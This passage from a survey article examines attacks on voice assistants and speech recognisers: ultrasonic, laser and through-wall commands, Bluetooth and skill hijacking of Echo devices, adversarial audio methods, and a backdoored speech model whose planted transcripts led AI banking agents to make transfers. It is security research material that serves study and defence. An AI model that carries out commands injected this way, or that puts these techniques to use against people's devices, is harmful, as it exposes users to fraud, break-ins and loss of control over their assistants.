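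The $5 price covers only the disc. Most of the tests used a laboratory signal generator, and the one on the aluminium strip also needed an amplifier. Someone must also fix the disc under the right table without being seen, but the attacker can hide a microphone there too, to listen to the assistant's replies. The first hidden command can turn down the phone's volume so that people nearby don't hear the replies. Five volunteers in the laboratory heard and felt nothing while the assistant on their phone was responding, as long as they did not look at the screen.

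### With ordinary loudspeakers

Each of these attacks requires someone to bring special equipment close to the victim. The security company Kaspersky, in *Voice assistants hear things we don’t*, gives this as a reason to doubt that such attacks will work outside a laboratory. The objection is much weaker if the victim's own loudspeaker can play the signal.

*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) showed how to send a command to a microphone without people hearing it. Ordinary loudspeakers can usually produce frequencies up to about 22,000 hertz, and few people hear much above 16,000, which leaves a band about 6,000 hertz wide. The attacker's voice signal is about that wide, but the usual method needs twice the width because it puts one copy of the voice above the carrier frequency and another below. The lower copy would spill into the audible range.

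The second copy is unnecessary. In the example with the 25,000 hertz carrier, the tones at 25,000 and 25,400 hertz are enough to produce the 400 hertz difference. Xia and colleagues leave out the lower copy so that the remaining signal fits into the available band. They can then hide it in the sound of a video, website or app. They report a maximum distance of 4.6 metres.

In one version of the attack, the loudspeaker and the microphone are in the same device. The attacker has to work quickly, because assistants mute or turn down their loudspeaker as soon as they detect the wake word. The assistant's reply is also a problem. On Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, replies use the same volume setting as other audio, so silencing them would also silence the attack. Siri has a separate setting for replies, so an attacker can silence them and continue the attack. In the other version, one device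 attacks another, such as a computer playing a website's sound near an Echo, and turning down the Echo doesn't affect the attack.

Near-ultrasonic signals are less reliably inaudible than true ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues avoided the range from 18,000 to 20,000 hertz because children can hear it. McKee and Noever (2023), in *Acoustic Cybersecurity*, tested signals from 16,000 to 22,000 hertz on Amazon's Echo Dot. They rely partly on age-related loss of high-frequency hearing to keep the signals unheard, so a teenager may hear a signal that middle-aged parents miss.

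### Clearer speech from the same loudspeakers

In *Sirens' Whisper* (March 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues improved the quality of the recovered speech. They used frequencies from 17,000 to 22,000 hertz and an ordinary commercial loudspeaker. They played known tones, recorded the output of several microphones, and calculated how the loudspeaker, room and microphone together change each frequency. They then altered the attack signal in the opposite way, so that the changes would largely cancel out and leave clear speech. Because they averaged the measurements over several devices and rooms, the method does not require measuring the victim's microphone.

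An Alibaba cloud service transcribed the recordings, which came from a Hikvision microphone, a Redmi Note 12 and an iPhone 14 Pro. With background noise at 50 or 60 decibels, it got between 2 and 4 per cent of the words wrong. That is accurate enough for long sentences and much better than Zhang and colleagues' result for "Hey", which was borderline.

Ling and colleagues also moved the loudspeaker from 1 metre to 4 metres away and found almost no loss. But they measured this by scoring a language model's answers to the transcribed text, which is only indirect evidence about the sound. A language model can often answer correctly even if a word in the transcript is wrong, whereas a wake-word detector receives only a single short phrase.

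For the listening test, 32 people aged 21 to 63 sat about a metre from a loudspeaker. They heard two background recordings, one with the hidden signal and one without, and then said which of the two a third recording matched. Across five kinds of background, including a quiet one, they were right between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This test is stricter than most tests of altered music, because the listeners could compare the two versions directly. However, it included no children or teenagers, the people most likely to hear 17,000 hertz.

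The researchers used the iPhone only as a recorder and passed the recordings to a transcription service or directly to audio-language models. Their results show that a modern phone's microphone can still turn near-ultrasound into clear speech, but they did not test whether Siri or any other phone assistant would wake up or carry out a command.

### With light

Light Commands, an attack from 2020, uses a laser whose brightness follows the voice signal. In a comparison of inaudible attacks, Xia and colleagues give its range as more than 100 metres, far beyond what ultrasound has achieved. They say it also requires a clear line of sight and special equipment.

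Microphones respond to light because light carries energy. The microphone in a phone or smart speaker is a small silicon chip with a thin membrane that moves with the air. Light entering the microphone's opening warms the membrane and the air beside it, which expand slightly. If the beam brightens and dims 400 times a second, the membrane moves at the same rate, much as it would for a 400 hertz tone. Light can also create a small current in the chip's circuits, as it does in a solar cell. The device then processes the resulting voltage as it would one produced by sound.

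This attack does not depend on the squared term, because the light's brightness varies at the frequencies of the voice. A microphone that rejects ultrasound therefore offers no protection against it.

Aiming the beam is difficult because the opening over a microphone may be only about a millimetre wide. At 100 metres, an error of one hundredth of a degree moves the spot by 17 millimetres. The attacker needs a steady mount, a way to see the target from far off, and a target that keeps still, so a phone in somebody's hand is a poor target. Spreading the beam makes it easier to hit the opening, but less of the light gets in.

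The beam must also reach the microphone directly. A wall or a closed curtain blocks it, and so does the speaker's own casing if the microphone opening faces away from the laser. Clear glass lets most of the light through, so a laser may work through a closed window that would stop Roy and colleagues' ultrasound. A speaker on a windowsill opposite other buildings is exposed, while one on a shelf beside the window probably isn't. If the laser is visible, anyone in the room may notice the bright spot.

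### The attacks compared

The ranges below come from different devices and different definitions of success, so they indicate how far each method can reach but do not rank the methods exactly.

| Attack | Equipment | Range | Tested on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, Zhang and colleagues | Signal generator, amplifier, ultrasonic loudspeaker | 2 cm to 1.75 m | 16 models, including an Echo and a car | Commands worked on 15 |
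| DolphinAttack, portable | Phone, small amplifier and transmitter | 27 cm | Apple Watch | Command worked |
| Long-range array, Roy and colleagues | 61 ultrasonic loudspeakers, 6 watts | 7.3 m on average, 9.1 m at most | Echo, Galaxy S6, iPhone 5S | Half of wake-word attempts worked at the average range |
| SurfingAttack, Yan and colleagues | Disc under the table, signal generator | Under 50 cm on fibreboard, 9.1 m on aluminium | 17 phones | 15 accepted commands on glass and steel |
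| Light Commands | Laser with varying brightness | Over 100 m | Voice-controlled devices | Works only with a clear line of sight |
| NUIT, Xia and colleagues | Ordinary loudspeaker | Up to 4.6 m | Devices with Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana | iPhone 6 Plus resisted |
| Sirens' Whisper, Ling and colleagues | Ordinary loudspeaker | 1 to 4 m | Three recording devices | Clear speech, but no assistant acted |

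The attacks reach long ranges only under unusual conditions, such as a metal table or an unobstructed view. NUIT has a shorter range but is easier to use on a stranger because it needs no special hardware.

### What limits ultrasound

Air absorbs ultrasound far more than it absorbs speech, so the signal fades faster than it would from distance alone. Because of the squared term, each decibel the ultrasound loses along the way makes the voice inside the device two decibels weaker.

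Direction matters because the waves are short. At 25,000 hertz a sound wave in air is about 1.4 centimetres long, compared with 86 centimetres at 400 hertz. Long waves bend around a mug or the arm of a sofa, but short ones travel in a beam that such objects block. They also reflect from walls and furniture, and the reflections can strengthen the signal in one spot and cancel it nearby. Ling and colleagues note that small changes of position or angle can therefore alter the signal considerably, but in their tests turning the source by 90 degrees reduced the scores only moderately.

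Ordinary loudspeakers, designed for music and speech, have trouble producing these frequencies. Their output becomes weak and uneven above about 17,000 hertz. Zhang and colleagues found that most phones could not generate a carrier above 24,000 hertz, although many of the devices they targeted responded best to higher ones. NUIT and Sirens' Whisper avoid the problem by using lower frequencies, which are closer to what people can hear.

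Raising the power eventually makes an ultrasonic command audible. Roy and colleagues point to research suggesting that this would happen even with perfect loudspeakers, because the air itself distorts very strong ultrasound. They leave open whether the human ear might do the same.

A filter in the microphone only helps if it removes the ultrasound before the distortion occurs. Two of Ling and colleagues' three recording devices, the iPhone 14 Pro and the Hikvision microphone, filter out frequencies near the ultrasonic range. The hidden speech came through on both, presumably because it had already formed at audible frequencies before the signal reached the filter. The filters in these devices mostly remove the evidence that ultrasound was present. The Redmi phone, which keeps the high frequencies, gave the attackers slightly worse results.

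The iPhone 6 Plus resisted both DolphinAttack and NUIT for a different reason. Xia and colleagues traced its resistance to an audio amplifier with unusually low gain, which keeps the squared term small. They don't recommend copying this design, because they found that it also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice.

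## What access does the attacker need?

An attacker who has prepared a working signal still has to get it to the victim's device. They might publish a video and wait for people to play it, stand outside a window, or tamper with the speech recogniser before the victim first uses it. These routes differ in how many people they reach and what traces they leave. An attacker with the necessary access can often do the same harm more simply.

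The table starts with access to the victim's surroundings and ends with access to the software. It leaves out emails and calendar invitations, which reach an assistant as text.

| What the attacker controls | How they get it | Who is within reach | Traces | Easier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loudspeaker in the room | Visit, or work in the building | People in that room | The loudspeaker | Speak to the assistant when nobody is there |
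| A place outside a door or window | Walk up, or live next door | One home at a time | Loud speech, witnesses | Force the door |
| Media the victim plays | Publish a video or buy an advert | Possibly millions | A public copy of the file | Use the same audience for an ordinary scam |
| A call or meeting | Ring, or get an invitation | The other participants | Call records, sometimes a recording | Persuade the victim directly |
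| A paired Bluetooth device | Spend half a minute near the speaker | One speaker | A spoken message, a list of paired devices | Give the command on the spot |
| An app or voice add-on | Get the victim to install or open it | Everyone who does so | A store listing and developer account | Ask the user for a password |
| A hacked loudspeaker nearby | Break into it over the internet | Homes with the same weak product | Altered software, network traffic | Spy through the hacked device |
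| The speech model | Corrupt a supplier or employee | Users of that model | An altered model that makes more errors | Alter the software that reads the transcripts |

### A loudspeaker in the room

Most of the experiments with garbled speech, altered music and ultrasound used a loudspeaker in the same room as the device. A guest, cleaner or flatmate could easily place one there. But many assistants accept commands in any voice, so anyone alone in the room can speak the command aloud. Hiding a loudspeaker is worthwhile only if the attacker wants to act later, or while the owner is there.

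Installing equipment makes more sense in places that strangers share, such as a lift or a waiting room, where new phones arrive every day. However, an investigator who connects several incidents with one building will know to search it for the equipment.

### Through a door, window or wall

A neighbour or passer-by may be able to command a smart speaker from outside. Walker, Zhang and colleagues measured how well plain speech gets through common barriers in *BarrierBypass* (2023). They used a cheap portable loudspeaker to play the wake word and the word "disarm", as a burglar might to switch off an alarm, and tested a second-generation Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini. They played each of 12 voices, half recorded from people and half synthetic, ten times in every position and at every volume.

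At 65 decibels, about the level of normal conversation, no command worked. The results below are for 85 decibels, which is very loud. The averages combine the published figures for recorded and synthetic voices. "Best" means the voice that worked most often in that position.

| Barrier | Distance behind it | Echo, average | Echo, best | Google, average | Google, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 cm | 86% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
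| Door | 2 m | 36% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Door | 4 m | 14% | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Window | 10 cm | 15% | 90% | 17% | 100% |
| Wall, no insulation | In a test box | 27% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Wall, insulated | In a test box | 18% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The door was the weakest barrier, partly because of the gap under it. By standard ratings, a door like this reduces sound by about 20 decibels and a double-glazed window by about 33, so an 85-decibel command arrives at roughly 65 decibels through the door and 52 through the window. Neither speaker responded when it was half a metre behind the window.

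The figures for the best voice matter because an attacker can buy the same model of speaker and rehearse at home. At 4 metres behind the door, 13 of 120 attempts on the Google speaker succeeded, eight of them with one man's voice. Choosing the best of 12 voices after ten tries each involves some luck, and a voice that scored ten out of ten might have a true success rate of only 75 per cent. But one synthetic voice woke the Echo every time through the window, both walls and, from up to 2 metres, through the door, which is hard to explain by chance.

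The rooms were quiet, and the researchers expect longer commands to be harder. They also put loudspeakers on drones, which could visit many windows in turn. With a fairly quiet drone, the best results were 100 per cent on the Echo and 90 per cent on the Google speaker. A second drone was as loud as the command, so the researchers had to raise the command to 95 decibels to get similar results.

Voice match may not stop such an attacker. An Echo and a Google speaker each accepted a synthetic copy of an enrolled user's voice, played through the door, in all ten attempts.

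Like any audible command, this one depends on the owner being out or busy elsewhere. Neighbours may hear it, and the assistant typically keeps a recording in its command history. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that professionals expect burglars to force their way in rather than attempt complicated hacking, but reply that speaking through a door is not complicated. They are right, but speaking through a door helps a burglar only if the assistant controls the lock or the alarm, which is difficult to find out from the doorstep.

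### Media and calls

An attacker can hide a signal in a video, song or advertisement without visiting the victim. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a weakness that might make such an attack possible. *CVE-2023-33248* (2023) reports that second- and third-generation Echo Dots with one version of the Alexa software acted on a "substantial fraction" of commands between 16,000 and 22,000 hertz.

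The weakness is in the device, but a video must still deliver those frequencies to it. Video platforms compress sound, which often removes the highest frequencies, and the victim's loudspeaker may reproduce them badly. The attacker also leaves a copy of the file where anyone can examine it. Somebody who can get a million people to watch a video could make money from them more dependably, for instance by linking to a fake shop.

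A caller reaches fewer people but can choose them. Anyone in a video meeting can play a sound through the other participants' loudspeakers, listen for a reaction and try again. Headphones prevent this, and the connection may spoil the signal. A traditional telephone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which rules out near-ultrasound, and meeting software often suppresses sounds that do not resemble speech. A caller who is already talking to the victim may also find it easier to persuade them to do something than to take over their smart speaker.

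### Making an Echo command itself

An attacker can also use the victim's Echo as the loudspeaker. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, researchers from Royal Holloway, University of London, and the University of Catania made an Echo play recorded commands, which its own microphones picked up and Alexa carried out. They found two usable ways to get the recordings onto the speaker.

One way to get access to an Echo is through Bluetooth. The attacker spends about 25 seconds near the Echo to pair a phone or laptop with it, which requires no PIN. That device can reconnect days later from outside the house if it is within radio range. Schneier (2022) pointed out in *Hacking Alexa through Alexa’s Speech* that the attacker therefore has to get close at least once.

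The other way is a skill that plays a radio station under the attacker's control. The victim must open it, perhaps after being tricked or because its name sounds like another skill's. The attacker can then change the broadcast at any time to command every Echo tuned in. Amazon reviewed skills before publishing them, but the skills' code ran on outside servers, so a developer could pass the review with a harmless version and alter it afterwards.

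As in the NUIT attack, the speaker lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, so the rest of a long command is too quiet to recognise. The researchers found a flaw in Bluetooth playback that let them keep the volume up. They tested a third-generation Echo Dot at half volume with ten synthetic voices, playing each command about 12 times in each position.

Without the flaw, the most successful voice turned off a light in 30 to 40 per cent of attempts when the Echo stood in the open. With objects close by, which reflect sound back to the microphones, the rate was 80 to 90 per cent. None of the voices dialled a ten-digit number. With the flaw, the same voice dialled the number in more than 90 per cent of attempts with objects nearby, but in fewer than 40 per cent beside a bare wall. The paper's headline success rate of 99 per cent applies only when the attacker uses the flaw and the Echo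 has objects around it.

In further tests using the flaw, the researchers controlled lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen number in 11 of 15 and changed a calendar in 8 of 9. All five attempted purchases went through, although one was for the wrong product.

All these rates come from attacks over Bluetooth. The researchers concentrated on Bluetooth because it works anywhere, while radio skills were available only in the United States. The volume flaw also doesn't help an attack through a radio station. The radio attack, which could reach many homes at once, therefore has the least evidence behind it.

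The researchers also visited three households and replaced each Echo with one of their own in the same position. In all three, they paired a device with it without anyone noticing. They later reconnected and gave commands from outside, in two cases from 8 metres away through two walls. But everyone in the same room heard the commands clearly, as did nearly everyone in the next room. One person there, behind a closed door, thought somebody was talking outside and could not make out the words. People farther away heard neither the command nor the reply, although one of them thought Alexa had said something.

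The attack therefore depends on timing, and the researchers suggest acting at night. They also tried hiding the commands in songs, but even at the best setting, only 2 in 100 altered songs produced a complete command when the Echo itself played them.

An Echo announces aloud that a Bluetooth device has connected. Half of the residents worked out what had happened, but none suspected an attack. One asked Alexa whether it was connected to anything, but Alexa did not reveal the connection.

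The researchers then opened a second skill that impersonated Alexa. It intercepted all 41 of the residents' requests and passed back Alexa's real answers about five seconds late. Everyone noticed the delay and blamed a bug, although one person restarted the device because its light was blinking. These reactions prove little about owners in general. Judging by the published percentages, there were about six participants. They knew that the Echo belonged to researchers who were watching them use it, so they would naturally blame the equipment.

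A visitor alone with an Echo could give it commands on the spot, without pairing. Bluetooth pairing lets the visitor give commands later, when the owner is asleep or away.

The researchers told Amazon about the problems in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium in severity but had not fixed them as of that November. In March 2022 Amazon told Threatpost that it monitored published skills for malicious behaviour. It also said it had dealt with skills that used long silences to stay open, as the impersonating skill had done, but that fix does not apply to Bluetooth.

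INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022) rates the attack's severity at 9.8 out of 10. Scores that high are normally for attacks that work over the internet without the victim's help. This attacker must either visit the victim or persuade them to open a skill, so Amazon's rating seems more reasonable.

### Apps and hacked loudspeakers

A phone app can use the same trick. *Alexa versus Alexa* describes earlier research in which an Android app played commands to the phone's own assistant when the owner was not listening. Another attack used the phone's sensors to guess whether anyone was nearby. Neither attack needed special permissions. Giving commands to the assistant mainly helps an app that lacks permissions the assistant may have, since an app with access to the owner's messages can read them directly.

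An attacker who hacks another device in the home can use its loudspeaker without going there. In Lyexa, an attack from 2019, a malicious device near an Echo jams the owner's request and uses ultrasound to redirect it to a malicious skill. A security flaw in one popular loudspeaker might expose thousands of homes to such attacks. But somebody who controls such a device may also be able to listen through its microphone or attack computers on the same network, neither of which requires the assistant.

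### Tampering with the speech model

An attacker who can change the speech model does not need to play any sound. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) gave several models a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's output when a trigger is present. The trigger was one person's ordinary voice. The models transcribed other people normally, but when the target spoke, they produced text the attackers had chosen.

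The attacker needs access during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a new use. A compromised supplier or a dishonest employee could provide it. Krčo and colleagues, at Imperial College London, first used audiobook recordings of 251 people to train each model to tell speakers apart. They then trained it on a mix of the target's speech with false transcripts and other people's speech with correct ones.

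The training used 20 minutes of the target's speech, two of them real and 18 produced by a voice-cloning program. Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, then replaced Judi Dench's words with the planted phrase in 90 per cent of recordings not used in the training. With the two real minutes alone, the rate was 73 per cent. Including four or six real minutes in the mix instead of two made almost no difference. Almost anyone who has given a talk or posted a few videos has published enough speech.

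Dench was the easiest target. For four other actors, the average rates were between 50 and 68 per cent. Other people's voices set off the backdoor in fewer than 2 per cent of the recordings in the main tests, but the figure was 11 per cent among the voices most like Naomi Watts's.

In another test, Whisper added a request for a $5,000 transfer to 93 per cent of Dench's recordings. The researchers gave those transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, as if they were the user's instructions. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o and three Claude models, made the transfer in 48 to 82 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 45 to 77 per cent of her recordings would have led to a payment.

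Anyone reading the transcript would see the request for money but not the trigger. The tampered model also made more mistakes with ordinary speech. On one standard test, its word error rate rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent. Further training on clean recordings almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, even without any recordings of the target. It was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model, where the backdoor still worked about a third of the time after one round of clean training.

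According to Zorz (2026), in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, the people most exposed are those who run someone else's speech model unmodified. That describes a company building a voice agent from a downloaded model better than it describes an Echo owner. To reach the Echo, an attacker would have to interfere with Amazon's own training. Anyone with that much access could probably alter the software that reads the transcripts instead, which would be simpler. The backdoor's one advantage is that testers are unlikely to set it off unless they happen to use the target's voice.

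### Reach and control

Routes that reach many devices usually give the attacker little control over any of them. If a broadcast reaches *N* devices and each carries out the command with probability *p*, the attacker can expect *N* × *p* successes. If a video plays near a million smart speakers and one in 10,000 carries out the command, the attacker gets 100 successes, but cannot choose the homes, does not know what the assistants there can do, and may never learn that the command worked. A broadcast therefore suits commands that benefit the attacker wherever they run, such as calling a number that charges a fee, but is a poor way to unlock a particular front door.

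An attacker close to one device can aim and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Attacks on an Echo just behind a window succeeded 15 per cent of the time on average. If attempts were independent, ten would give an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. They are not, because a voice that has failed once will probably fail again. In Walker and colleagues' tests, a single voice produced half of the Echo's successes through the window. An attacker who can see or hear the result can change the voice, volume or position, but each further attempt gives the neighbours another chance to notice.

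The two methods in *Alexa versus Alexa* differ in the same way. A radio skill can command many distant Echos at once, but only if their owners open it, and the attacker loses each Echo when its owner turns the station off. Bluetooth reaches one Echo at a time and lets the attacker reconnect at will. The impersonating skill gives a distant attacker some of the missing information, because the owner's requests may show when the house is likely to be empty.

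Every copy of the backdoored speech model responds to the same person's voice, so the attacker gets another attempt each time that person speaks. But the attacker has to choose the instruction during training, before knowing which assistant will receive it or what that assistant has permission to do.

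## Must each attack be tailored to its target?

An attacker may have to adapt a hidden command to the model that transcribes it, the microphone that picks it up, the room it crosses or the person who owns the device. Few attacks need all four adaptations, and some take much less work per victim than others. A song that fools the speech recogniser behind one Echo may work on every other Echo that uses the same model, but a volume setting chosen for one living room helps only in that room.

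### Model, microphone, room and person

Attackers usually have to tailor adversarial audio to one particular speech recogniser. They don't need to know the model when they use ultrasound to carry ordinary speech, because any recogniser should understand the voice that the microphone recovers. The same is true of commands sent by laser or spoken aloud through a door.

An ultrasonic attacker has to tune the signal to the target's microphone, because the carrier frequencies that work differ between devices. A laser attacker must know where the microphone's opening is. A command hidden in a song must still work after the loudspeaker and microphone distort it.

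Room echoes affect adversarial audio, but Yakura and Sakuma avoided tailoring their clips to one room by accounting for the echoes of many rooms at once. Ultrasound depends more on a clear path to the device than on echoes.

Tailoring to a person can mean copying an enrolled voice, choosing music that the owner would play or waiting until the owner is asleep.

| Attack | Model | Microphone | Room | Person |
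|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech through a door | No | No | Volume and position | Voice, if the device checks it; time of day |
| Ultrasound carrying speech | No | Yes | Clear path, short range | Voice, if the device checks it |
| Laser | No | Position of the opening | Clear line of sight | Voice, if the device checks it |
| Garbled speech, black-box | A few trials | Little | Volume above the background noise | A time when nobody will investigate |
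| Command hidden in music | Yes | Some | Yes, or allowance for many rooms | Music the owner would play |
| Sound that alters the owner's own request | Yes | Some | Yes | A recording of the request |
| Backdoor in the speech model | Yes, during training | No | No | Recordings of the target's voice |

### Attacking a model from the outside

The recognisers behind Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant are black boxes to an attacker. One way round this is to use distortions that most recognisers ignore, as in the garbled speech that Abdullah's team published in 2019. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey by some of the same researchers, reports that this takes about ten queries and a few seconds per sound, but that nobody had used it to hide a chosen command in audio that sounds clean.

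An attacker who wants clean-sounding music can send recordings to the target, note its transcriptions, and train a local substitute model to respond the same way. Because the attacker knows everything about the substitute, they can use white-box methods on it and hope the result also works on the target.

An attacker can also do without a substitute and find the right changes by trial and error, querying the target each time. This is harder with speech than with pictures. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) blended a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and Google's image service labelled the result a cat with 89 per cent confidence. When they blended recordings of "stop" and "backward", Google's speech service returned nothing, and without an answer an attacker cannot tell whether the last change helped.

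### Devil's Whisper

The best-documented attack with a substitute model is *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers attacked Google Assistant on a phone, a Google Home Mini, a first-generation Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell online transcription, and the researchers assumed that each company's transcription service works much like its assistant. IBM sells transcription but has no such assistant, so they simulated one by playing the sounds, recording them and submitting the recordings to IBM's service.

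For each target, the researchers chose ten commands, such as "Echo, open my door". They recorded these in 14 synthetic voices, varied the speed and background noise, and sent the recordings to the online service. They kept only the recordings that the service transcribed correctly, because recognisers differ in which distortions they tolerate. About 1,500 queries were enough to train a substitute recogniser, which only had to imitate the target on ten commands. This is far easier than copying a whole recogniser.

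The researchers then adjusted a song using two models in turn. They used a large public Kaldi model to give the song the general features of the command, and the substitute model to adapt these features to the target. Along the way, they sent some versions to the real service to check their progress. In one run, Amazon's service first transcribed "I don't" from the music, then "notification", and finally "clear notification".

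The table shows how many of the ten commands succeeded in October 2019. The last column gives the results with the public model alone.

| Target | File sent to the online service | Played to the device | Played to the device, public model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Google Home Mini | 10 (same service) | 9 | 4 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Amazon Echo | 4 | 10 | 0 |
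| IBM, simulated device | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Amazon's service misheard some of the commands even in clear synthetic speech, which the Echo always understood. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two use different models or that the Echo accepts a weaker match.

The paper's headline success rate of 98 per cent comes from the middle column, where 49 of the 50 commands succeeded. A command counted as a success if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays. On Google Assistant, the ten commands worked in 120 of 300 plays, or 40 per cent. "Call 911" worked 19 times out of 30 and "open YouTube" only four. An attacker whose song plays once in a stranger's home should therefore expect a success rate closer to 40 per cent than to 98, even if conditions there match the laboratory's.

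The laboratory conditions also favoured the attack. The songs played at 65 to 75 decibels, about as loud as conversation or music in a living room, over background noise of about 50 decibels. One command reached the Echo from 2 metres and one reached Cortana from 50 centimetres, but in a further test of eight commands the loudspeaker was only 5 to 15 centimetres from the device.

That test compared Devil's Whisper with mixing a spoken command into a song. The Devil's Whisper songs worked in 46 of 80 plays. When the researchers made the spoken commands equally quiet relative to the music, seven of the eight commands never worked. With the voice turned up, they worked about as often as Devil's Whisper, but 43 per cent of listeners recognised more than half of the command's words at first hearing. None of the 70 listeners did so with Devil's Whisper. However, two thirds heard noise in its songs,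 and only 17.5 per cent thought they sounded normal.

More queries alone did not improve the attack. When the researchers used 5,100 queries and no public model, one of four commands worked on Google's online service and none worked on the Google devices. Using two public models without imitating the target was not much better. The choice of song also mattered. The researchers tried four commands with each of the 100 songs in a Billboard chart, and each command worked on the online services with between 56 and 60 of the songs.

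### Fewer queries and less feedback

Devil's Whisper used the confidence score that the online services returned with each transcript. Most commercial services now return only the text, according to *ALIF* (2024), which makes the method less practical.

An attack called Occam needs only the text that the speech recogniser returns. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports that it succeeded every time against commercial recognisers, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.4 decibels, which means the added sound had about 4 per cent of the original's power. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the target and learns everything by querying it. *ALIF* describes the attack's cost as high.

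A second version, NI-Occam, gets no feedback from the target. It worked 52 per cent of the time on average against Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, the Echo and a product from the Chinese company iFlytek. The added sound was stronger, at about 11 per cent of the original's power. This version is particularly relevant to Apple's devices, because Chen's team found no public Apple transcription service to query.

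In *KENKU*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) attacked eight commercial systems, five with sound files and three physically. They report better results than five earlier attacks.

PhantomSound instead changes how a recogniser transcribes the victim's own command. The attacker records the victim giving a command, works out a short sound that alters its transcription, and plays that sound when the victim next says the same thing. Finding a sound that caused any wrong transcription took about 300 queries and five minutes. Finding one that produced a phrase of the attacker's choice took about 1,500 queries and 25 minutes. Guo and colleagues say this was 93.1 and 65.5 per cent less, respectively, than the best earlier attacks required. If those percentages refer to queries, the earlier attacks needed about 4,300 in each case.

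Guo's team tested four online services and five targets over the air, including a Google Home, an Alexa device and the same kind of simulated IBM device. Because the command comes from a living person, the attack also got past three liveness checks. However, it depends more on the individual victim than the other attacks do. The attacker needs a hidden microphone, a hidden loudspeaker and a victim who repeats the command, and must play the sound at roughly the right moment.

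Devil's Whisper used 1,500 queries to train a substitute for ten commands, not counting the later checks on the songs, while PhantomSound used 1,500 for a single attack. Both used far fewer than earlier attacks that relied on queries alone, which needed hundreds of thousands for one sound, according to Abdullah and colleagues.

### Do attacks transfer between recognisers?

If a song made for one recogniser worked on the others, an attacker could prepare it on a public model without querying the target. Attacks on image recognisers often transfer like this, even between very different models. Abdullah and colleagues tested whether attacks on speech recognisers do too.

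Researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used to start training. They then altered 98 recordings so that one copy would transcribe them as phrases such as "turn off all the cameras", which produced 17,243 sounds that worked on that copy. No other copy transcribed any of these sounds as the chosen phrase or included the phrase among its ten most likely transcriptions. The result was the same when the copies started from the same random numbers, and with 239,968 sounds made by a second method.

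They attribute the failure to small random variations that graphics processors introduce into the calculations during training. Two models with identical settings therefore draw the boundaries between phrases in different places, and a sound that just crosses a boundary in one model may fall short in the other. This explains why the copies differ, but it can't be the whole reason for the failure, since image recognisers differ too and attacks still transfer between them. The length of the output probably matters as well, because an attack on an image recogniser needs only one wrong label, while a hidden command has to produce several words in the right order.

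In another experiment that supports this, they aimed for the recogniser's second most likely transcription, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", rather than an unrelated command. The attacks transferred in 6.5 per cent of cases with quiet changes and 40 per cent with louder ones. For the third most likely transcription, the rates fell to 3 and 31 per cent. A useful command is much further from the words in the original recording than these alternatives are.

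Chen, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom had worked on Devil's Whisper, disputed the conclusion in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021). They argued that the sounds in the earlier test fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that a change that could survive added noise would transfer better. When they used the same basic method but added noise during the calculation, five of ten phrases transferred from an early version of DeepSpeech to Microsoft's online service. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 sounds transferred.

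These figures make transfer look easier than it would be in practice. Chen and colleagues counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcriptions, while an assistant normally acts on only one. The 92 sounds were successive versions of one altered song, so the 87 successes are closer to one success than to 87 separate ones. The added sound had between 6 and 41 per cent of the song's power, and the researchers supplied every sound as a file. Still, half of the phrases transferred to a commercial model the researchers knew nothing about, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that transfer almost always fails.

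Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, compared DeepSpeech with a more modern design and found that attacks transferred between them only to a limited extent. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) examined programs that clean up speech rather than recognise it, though they process similar signals. Changes to the audio that were masked from human hearing did not transfer even between three versions of the same program.

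By contrast, AudioShield, a privacy tool that adds sound to a recording to prevent software from transcribing it, worked on all four commercial transcription services tested in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025). Three rival methods, which the researchers trained to produce "open the door", did well on some services and badly on others.

The strongest recent evidence of transfer comes from Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*. They altered recordings to confuse public models such as OpenAI's Whisper, then tried them on private versions that had received further training in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. On average, the changes raised the word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent, although they were made without querying the private versions. The changes were very quiet, with at most about 0.2 per cent of the recording's power.

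However, AudioShield and the attack in *TransferBreaker* only need to make the transcript wrong, whereas a hidden command must make the recogniser produce particular words. The studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore show that an unfamiliar recogniser is fairly easy to confuse, especially if it is closely related to a public one. They do not overturn the earlier finding that a chosen command seldom transfers unless the attacker changes the sound strongly or sends the target some queries.

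### When an update breaks the attack

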